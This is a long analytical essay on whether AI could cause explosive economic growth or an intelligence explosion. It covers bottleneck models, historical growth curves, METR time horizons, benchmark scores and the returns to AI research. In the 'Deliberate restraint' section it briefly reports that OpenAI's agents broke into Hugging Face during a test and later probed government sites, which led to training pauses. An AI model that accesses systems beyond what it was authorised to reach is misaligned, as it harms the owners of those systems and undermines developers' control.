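Workers earn about two-thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI takes over half of this work, roughly everything a person could do remotely on a computer, so *s*, the share of GDP that is automated, is one-third. With an elasticity of 1/2, the exponent is 1, so making that third of the economy infinitely productive multiplies total output by 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5.

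A journey works the same way at this elasticity. If a 20-minute stage of an hour-long trip becomes instantaneous, the trip still takes 40 minutes, so a driver can make one and a half trips in the time one took before.

The table shows how many times its original level output can reach under different assumptions.

| Share of GDP that machines produce without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
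| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two-thirds (all labour) | 1.6 | 3 | 9 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

The last column uses the elasticity from Davidson's compute-centric model, where a ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of 2/3. Davidson and Jones therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about its strength. By March 2026, Jones and Tonetti had lowered their main estimate of σ to 0.3, which cuts the gain from automating cognitive work to about 19% (they report 18%).

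The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, and one review of them puts the average at 0.3. Computers provide a more direct test. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became abundant. That share did rise from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3%.

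The 50% figure is a one-off gain, less than a single doubling of output. Spread over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which is large by historical standards but far short of a singularity. The calculation also treats displaced workers as idle. If they moved into the remaining work and were good at it, output there could rise by up to 50%, and total output could reach up to 2.25 times its old level.

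### What happens when the last weak link goes

The limit is fixed only if the set of automated tasks is fixed, and machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti think this has driven most past growth. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is rough. It relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated, an approach Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", and an earlier version of the paper put the loss at 134%.

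Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. If they never take over 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, output still rises many times over, but growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has been close to zero. In this case, weak links stop growth from accelerating. If machines eventually take over every task, however, growth can explode.

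Their simulations include both automated production and automated research. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. So the leading economic model of bottlenecks produces a singularity under one set of assumptions, though a slow one that follows decades of moderate growth.

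These dates are unstable. In early March 2026, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* cited forecasts from the same paper of output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger considers even that too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier. Nobody can settle this disagreement from the formula, since the answer depends on how soon machines can do the tasks that are now hardest to automate.

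Another difficulty is that the model's list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a better way of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till soil. They acknowledge that this leaves out new products that require tasks nobody did before. An economy might grow by making more of what machines can produce on their own, even if human labor limits the output of other products. But people would have to want the machine-made products enough to make up for the scarcity of the others.

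Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, adds land, natural resources and political change to the list of weak links. It concludes that AI's effect on total growth will be modest for a decade or two, which predicts a delay for the economy as a whole. Software research doesn't need kindergarten teachers or new land, so it could accelerate while most other industries kept their old pace.

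Weak links may also make AI more dangerous, because an attacker needs to break only one of the links that production depends on. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The largest economic benefits could therefore arrive long after the first serious risks.

### Experiments that thinking can't replace

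Kevin Kelly's objection concerns science more than economics. His essay *Thinkism* (2008) criticises the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly argues that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the human body ages by reading everything scientists have written, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Obtaining it requires experiments, and greater intelligence wouldn't make cells grow faster. Similarly, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to find out what happens inside one.

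Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and five more to test on patients. Designing it instantly would only halve the total time. A machine researcher that thought a thousand times faster than a human would still have to wait five years for the trial, because the patients would recover no faster.

AlphaFold supports both sides of this argument. It predicts in minutes protein structures that might take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it could replace many later experiments only because DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

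Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment and run many at once, so Kelly's objection doesn't imply a fixed speed limit for science as a whole. If each improvement has to wait for a test of fixed length, growth can't become infinite, just as it can't with the hardware delays in the speed-doubling argument. But how fast it can get depends on how long the test takes. Chip factories and clinical trials involve long waits, while software experiments may take hours or weeks, which would allow a takeoff too fast for most institutions to follow.

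### From code to useful products

Early evidence from programming shows that much of a speedup can be lost before it reaches the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

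A bottleneck could explain a gap of this size. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, then coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and find reviewers for the code. This is only an illustration, since programmers with AI might also write more code for the same result, and the 2.8 figure reflects a 180% increase, the top of the range. Counts of releases and downloads also exclude software that a company writes for its own use, which at an AI company could include the tools that speed up its research.

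Even a finished product can take decades to change how people work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on this delay. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own delays, so methods can advance very fast while applications and adoption remain slow.

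Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example of slow adoption. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't help much on its own. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, and they had to learn by trial and error how to organise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be especially slow where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, because users need to know when a system will fail.

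This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the economy. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their own systems immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. If AI research accelerated inside a few companies while everybody else adopted AI slowly, output would keep growing at a normal rate and the acceleration would not show up in economic statistics. Slow adoption would delay the effects and some of the revenue that pays for research, but it would stop the research only if investors lost patience.

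### Deliberate restraint

People can also slow AI down on purpose, and in 2026 companies began to do so. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. By 25 September OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Political support for a longer slowdown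 is uncertain, because four days later President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the agency's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Pauses of a few weeks delay acceleration without removing its causes. A lasting agreement could do more, but it would have to cover competitors who gain by breaking it. Restraint could also make the eventual change more sudden if capable systems accumulate unused. Christiano allows this as the one exception to his case for a gradual takeoff. A pause in training would leave fewer such systems to accumulate, though factories would still be producing chips.

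## Whether past progress came in curves or in jumps

Doubling times give a simple test of whether progress has come in curves or in jumps. They stay constant in exponential growth and shrink in hyperbolic growth, while a discontinuity shows up as an isolated leap. The test applies equally to world population, a single technology and AI, but the good data it needs are often missing.

### The doomsday formula

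Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. The three were electrical engineers. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. Growth should then speed up as numbers rise. Their formula was:

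N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

*N* is the number of people and τ is the number of years left before the population would become infinite, which the fit put in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, with *N* proportional to 1/τ. The fit's typical error was about 7% over nearly two thousand years. Apparently as a joke, the paper gave the exact date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

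The formula's estimates stayed close to the actual population for a surprisingly long time. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, compared with an actual 5.3 billion. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and in the 1980s it was 1.8%, when the formula required 2.4%. The total therefore stayed close to the curve for more than a decade after growth had fallen below the required rate, so a good match in totals can hide a slowdown that doubling times would reveal. For the start of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the real population.

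The economist Michael Kremer later explained why population might follow such a curve. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people, not richer ones. Let *A* be the level of technology, *p* the population, *g* each person's inventiveness and α the power to which output rises with labour:

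(dA/dt)/A = g · p

p ∝ A^(1/(1 − α))

(dp/dt)/p = g · p/(1 − α)

The last line follows from the other two and makes the growth rate of population proportional to population, which gives a hyperbola. Over 37 periods between a million years ago and 1990, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. By that rule, today's population should be growing at more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%. A fuller version of the model accounts for this by assuming that people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

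Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut several populations off from one another. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then mainland Australia, which is also their order by land area. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and fire-making, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but the order is what the theory predicts.

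### Ten thousand years of output

For the last century or so, output has been a better measure than population, because growth has made people richer as well as more numerous. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long world output took to double, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. The last column below adds a pure hyperbola for comparison, starting with the same thousand-year doubling and halving the time for each later one.

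| World output finished doubling in | Years the doubling took | Years on a pure hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |
| Later | more than 20 | 2 |

The two columns stay fairly close until 1960 and then separate completely. World output has grown roughly exponentially since then, and it has recently taken slightly longer to double.

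Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more flexible curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate rises with output, but chance events such as a plague or a lucky run of inventions affect everything that comes later. Roodman simulated twenty histories that all began with the economy of 10,000 BC. Output became infinite by 3000 BC in one of them, and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model has the right form, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

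He then checked how well the model could predict each figure from earlier ones. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. The four figures since 1990 were all low. So the industrial revolution was a bigger change than random variation around one smooth trend would normally produce, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the trend implies.

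### Hanson's eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history as a few long eras of exponential growth with relatively quick changes between them. In the version he prefers, the eras can overlap and support one another:

| Era | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
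| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model's average error is 1.7%. A simpler one that adds up four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004, is off by 10%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the hyperbola, because more adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit. The four exponentials have eight, a size and a growth rate for each, and a hyperbola has only two or three.

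A better test of a model is whether it predicts figures it wasn't fitted to. With data only up to 1900, the four exponentials predict that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version predicts 22-fold growth. It has also done badly since he published it. If industry doubles every 6.3 years and drew level with the older economy in 2020, world output should have been growing at about 5.5% a year by then. In Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year.

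Hanson's reading implies a more sudden transition than the hyperbola does. If the next era speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The forecast is based on only three past changes, and the earliest, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, was hardly a change between two economies.

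Roodman has pointed out that Hanson's eras could also end in a singularity. An era in which output doubles every two weeks might be followed within months by one in which it doubles every few hours. If each era contains about the same number of doublings and is a hundred times as fast as the last, the eras shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

### How good the early figures are

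*1960*, a popular essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines an ancient Egyptian economist who plots the growth of his time and predicts that it will become infinite in the early twenty-first century. No ancient Egyptian had such figures, and modern scholars don't really have them either. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer used, joked that they had occasionally pulled their numbers out of the sky.

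Ben Garfinkel examined these figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off change fits the data at least as well, and the most reliable archaeological figures are slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth.

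Early population estimates are weak evidence that growth accelerated. By Kremer's estimates, the population grew at 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and at 0.073% from then until 1600. The apparent acceleration depends on his estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. If the true number was 1.5 times as large, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and most of the acceleration disappears. If it was twice as large, growth slowed down. Paul Christiano, in a comment on the essay, thought the error could easily be larger than a factor of 1.5.

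Kremer considered the risk that whoever constructed the population figures already had a theory in mind. He thought McEvedy and Jones believed in sudden inventions followed by long plateaus, which would have made a hyperbola harder to find in their figures. That is some reassurance about deliberate or unconscious bias, but it doesn't make estimates that are simply guesses any more reliable.

Christiano accepted most of Garfinkel's points about the early data but not his conclusion. He argued that without those figures, people should rely on their prior expectations and on the better data since 1500, which three separate exponentials fit terribly. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* describes something in between. Population grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 2,100 years, then gradually faster, and it followed a hyperbola only from about 1700.

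Some of the disagreement concerns what counts as hyperbolic. Roodman writes the growth rate as:

(dy/dt)/y = s · y^B

Here *y* is output or population and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is 1, growth follows a plain hyperbola. In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above 0 makes *y* infinite at some finite date *T*. Roodman's own estimate of *B* for world output is about 0.55, which makes each doubling take 68% as long as the one before. The growth rate on such a curve is 1/(B(T − t)), so if *T* is 2047, output should have grown by about 6.5% in 2019. It grew at roughly half that rate, and better ancient figures would not change this.

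Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in separate episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes have all ended. The evidence for the period since 1500 seems good enough to show a long acceleration, but not to settle whether it was one curve or a few jumps close together. Nobody knows which pattern growth followed before 1500.

### What the long record implies for AI

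The feedback behind the earlier acceleration may have been real despite the later slowdown. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Coefficient Giving explains both the acceleration over the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of the richest economies over the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the same rate. AI could restore the feedback, because a company can spend its profits on more machine researchers.

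Roodman illustrates the full feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles all four. Output quadruples, because twice the inputs are used twice as effectively. This pays for four times as much investment, which triples every input in the next generation and raises output ninefold, to 36. The acceleration depends on technology responding to investment. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment, and growth settles at a steady rate.

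If Davidson's explanation is right, AI should raise growth gradually as machines replace more of the missing researchers. Hanson's eras imply a different pattern, in which a fast-growing sector starts too small to notice and then comes to dominate the economy. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total growth is 3.1% in the first year, 5.6% in the sixth, 12% in the eighth and 45% in the eleventh. Growth rises smoothly throughout, but anyone watching only the total would have few years of warning. Christiano accepts that past changes may have looked abrupt for this reason, and thinks AI could repeat the pattern, though probably not fast enough to fail his test for a slow takeoff.

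If the industrial revolution was a one-off change, as in Garfinkel's account, history gives less reason to expect another acceleration but doesn't rule one out, so it supports no specific prediction about AI. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, even though its writer expects AI to transform the economy. It seems wrong to treat any of these curves as a forecast. They have been poor guides to growth since around 1960, and whether they become useful again depends on whether machines can do the work that more people would have done if population growth hadn't slowed.

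### Jumps in single technologies

The whole economy can grow smoothly even when individual technologies improve in jumps, because thousands of advances average out. The research group AI Impacts therefore looked for jumps in particular measures of technology. It expressed the size of each jump as years of progress at the previous rate. For example, doubling a record that had been improving by 1% a year amounts to about 70 years of progress at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years, large if it is worth at least 100, and robust if it clearly departs from the past trend however one draws that trend.

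The group examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, of which 39 were equal to at least a hundred. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a large jump. However, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events as both large and robust, including the first nuclear weapons, and five more as moderate and robust.

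We can't use these numbers to estimate how often technologies jump in general, because the group began with cases that somebody had suggested as possible jumps and then dropped those that looked weak after a little research. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by starting from a list of 50 technologies. The author judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those. This gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and the author suspects even this may be too high. The figure also covers a technology's whole history, so the chance of a large jump in any particular decade is smaller.

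This yardstick is hard to apply to AI. If a measure doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold. An AI system could improve a thousandfold overnight without counting as a "moderate" jump, because that is less than three and a half years of progress at that rate. AI will almost certainly look continuous by this definition, but a fast earlier trend would not give people more time to prepare for the overnight improvement. The survey is therefore better evidence that technologies in general rarely jump than that AI will not take people by surprise.

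### AI's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the last from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The doubling times are calculated from the release dates.

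| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 2.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.1 months |

The doubling times have become shorter overall, but not steadily, and a different choice of models would give a different pattern. METR's own estimates, which use many more models, put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either hyperbolic growth or a single change from slower to faster exponential growth would produce this kind of shortening.

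If the doubling time had kept shrinking, estimates later in 2026 should have been below 89 days, but they were closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), though it measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic gave about four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR can't say much about what has happened since, because it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length.

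*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the LessWrong forum, fits the time horizons with a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, argues that the post contains a serious error and that an exponential fits the data better. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it would be unreasonable to give any faster-than-exponential fit to these measurements more than about 5% weight. That seems too confident now that METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its long-run figure. But the later estimates of four months are a good reason not to expect the curve to become infinite on a finite date.

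### A steadier index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

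By Epoch's account, progress sped up once and has been steady for two years. This looks more like a jump in growth rate than a hyperbola, though the jump was moderate and happened within ordinary AI development. Epoch's estimate deserves more trust than the four scores alone because it uses every record-setting model. The four scores rise by 9.5 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 11.5 between o1 and GPT-5, and 15.8 between GPT-5 and Astra, which could easily look like continuous acceleration. The difference shows how much the apparent shape depends on a few points.

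Capability, like strength at chess, has no natural unit, so a straight line on the index can't show whether AI's usefulness grows linearly, exponentially or faster.

### Why test scores jump

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

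All three scores come from comparable conditions. On the same day, the foundation also ran Astra with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. Those features added 37 points without any change in the model, so a chart that mixed the two methods would show a false jump in capability.

Even the like-for-like rise, however, could come from smooth improvement. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 50 times:

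| Mistakes per step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.63% | 73% |

The error rate halves at every row, which is ordinary exponential progress, but the score goes from almost nothing to more than half in three halvings. The score can't keep rising at that pace, because it can't exceed 100%. A test with a maximum score therefore tends to produce an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

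A common way to remove this effect is to use the odds of success instead of the percentage. If we treat ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July, or roughly threefold a month. They rose another 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, slightly less than threefold a month. Three points from two companies' models can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of a break in the underlying ability between March and September.

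Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that people care whether a whole task gets finished, not about the odds of getting each step right. If a job is worthless until all 50 steps are right, a model that makes mistakes on 10% of steps is nearly useless, while one that makes them on 1% can finish most such jobs. The model's economic value would then jump even though its error rate fell smoothly. How often this happens depends on how often people can check the steps and correct mistakes along the way. Programmers often can, which is one reason early coding assistants were useful despite frequent errors.

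Tests also stop being informative once models score near the top, because scores then stay almost flat however fast AI improves. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch, which runs the test, considered it exhausted.

### Telling a hyperbola from an exponential

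A short, noisy series often fits both exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose a time horizon rises from 10 minutes to 640 minutes in two years. It could be growing exponentially, doubling every four months. It could also be following the curve 10 × (48/(48 − t))⁶, where *t* is in months, which passes through the same two points and becomes infinite four years after the start. This curve belongs to the same family as the hyperbola but bends less sharply.

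| Month | Exponential | Curve that becomes infinite at month 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 28 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 12 | 80 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 18 | 226 minutes | 168 minutes |
| 24 | 640 minutes | 640 minutes |
| 30 | 30 hours | 60 hours |
| 36 | 85 hours | 683 hours |
| 42 | 241 hours | 43,700 hours |

If the second curve were correct, an exponential drawn through the middle of the first five points would miss each of them by no more than about 20%. METR's measurements aren't precise enough to rule out the second curve. Its March 2026 correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered some recent values by up to 20% without any new tests. Yet the two forecasts differ eightfold a year after the last measurement, and by a factor of about 180 six months after that.

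Even rough data can rule out some curves. A plain hyperbola that rose from 10 to 640 minutes in two years would have reached only 20 minutes after the first year, a quarter of the exponential value. Longer series also help if the method of measurement stays the same. But the data can't distinguish an exponential from the gentler curves that still become infinite, and these are the ones people usually fit.

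Cam Pedersen's half-joking post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) shows how fitting curves to past progress can go wrong. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and calculated a date for the singularity, to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034. The measures were scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

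The procedure searched for the end date that made a hyperbola fit each measure best. Four of the five measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant end is nearly a straight line, so the "best" date was wherever the search stopped. The Copilot series had only two points, which any hyperbola of this kind can match perfectly. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date, and Pedersen used that one. Correcting mistakes that a reader found in three of the MMLU scores therefore didn't change the predicted date of the singularity.

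Pedersen acknowledges all this and concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. But the first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the fits. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten out even if the models keep improving. The evidence for the second half is a count of papers that use a fashionable word, and such a count can look hyperbolic until people lose interest.

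## Whether AI research speeds itself up

Several kinds of growth fit the same past scores, so fitting curves to them can't settle whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Studying the feedback from better AI to faster AI research may tell us more. The strength of that feedback depends on how much research speeds up as AI improves, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists have tried to estimate both, and AI companies published a growing number of their own figures in 2026.

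People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. According to a note from METR (2026), some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself without people. Some feedback plainly exists already, but it is much less clear whether it could keep progress accelerating without ever more people and chips.

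### The returns to research

The standard model has two quantities. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and *R* is all the research done so far. Efficiency rises as a power of cumulative research:

S = R^r

The exponent *r* is the returns to research, so efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles once. When AI does all the research, twice the efficiency means twice as many machine researchers on the same chips. With suitable units, research then accumulates at the rate *S*:

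dR/dt = S = R^r

For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the machines also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| Returns to research (*r*) | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Limit for all doublings |
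|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months | about 55 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | none |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | none |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If *r* is just above 1, the acceleration is drawn out. With an *r* of 1.2, efficiency doubles five times in the first two years, and the sixth doubling still takes more than three months. Efficiency in that case follows S = (T/(T − t))⁶, the same kind of curve that was so hard to tell from an exponential when fitted to time horizons. A plain hyperbola, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, would require *r* to be infinite.

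Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and continuing the pattern leads to infinite progress after eight months. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if the work per doubling more than doubles each time.

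Steady exponential growth requires an *r* of exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument for a sudden break relies on this. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold *r* near 1 by restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow. Many countries did something similar during the COVID pandemic, and infections stayed roughly level for long periods when forecasters had expected them to soar or die out.

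Progress could still start fast if *r* is below 1. With millions of machine researchers at work, as in Davidson's earlier model, Eth and Davidson expect that efficiency might at first double in a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still improve roughly thirtyfold in under a year, which by their very rough estimate is similar to a year of recent progress, including gains from new chips.

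*r* also cannot stay the same forever, because no fixed set of chips can do unlimited work. But the limit may be far off. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while developers in early 2025 were already using close to 10²⁶ to train their largest systems. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore be a hundredfold improvement, or nearly seven doublings, and nothing suggests that the brain is the best design.

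### How large r is

People can estimate *r* before AI does any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Research effort grew more slowly, which puts *r* above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's estimates for four other fields. The last column below shows what each value would mean in the standard model.

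| Field | Central estimate of *r* | If the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | infinite after 33 months |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | infinite after 26 months |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | each doubling takes 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | infinite after 8 years |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | infinite after 15 months |

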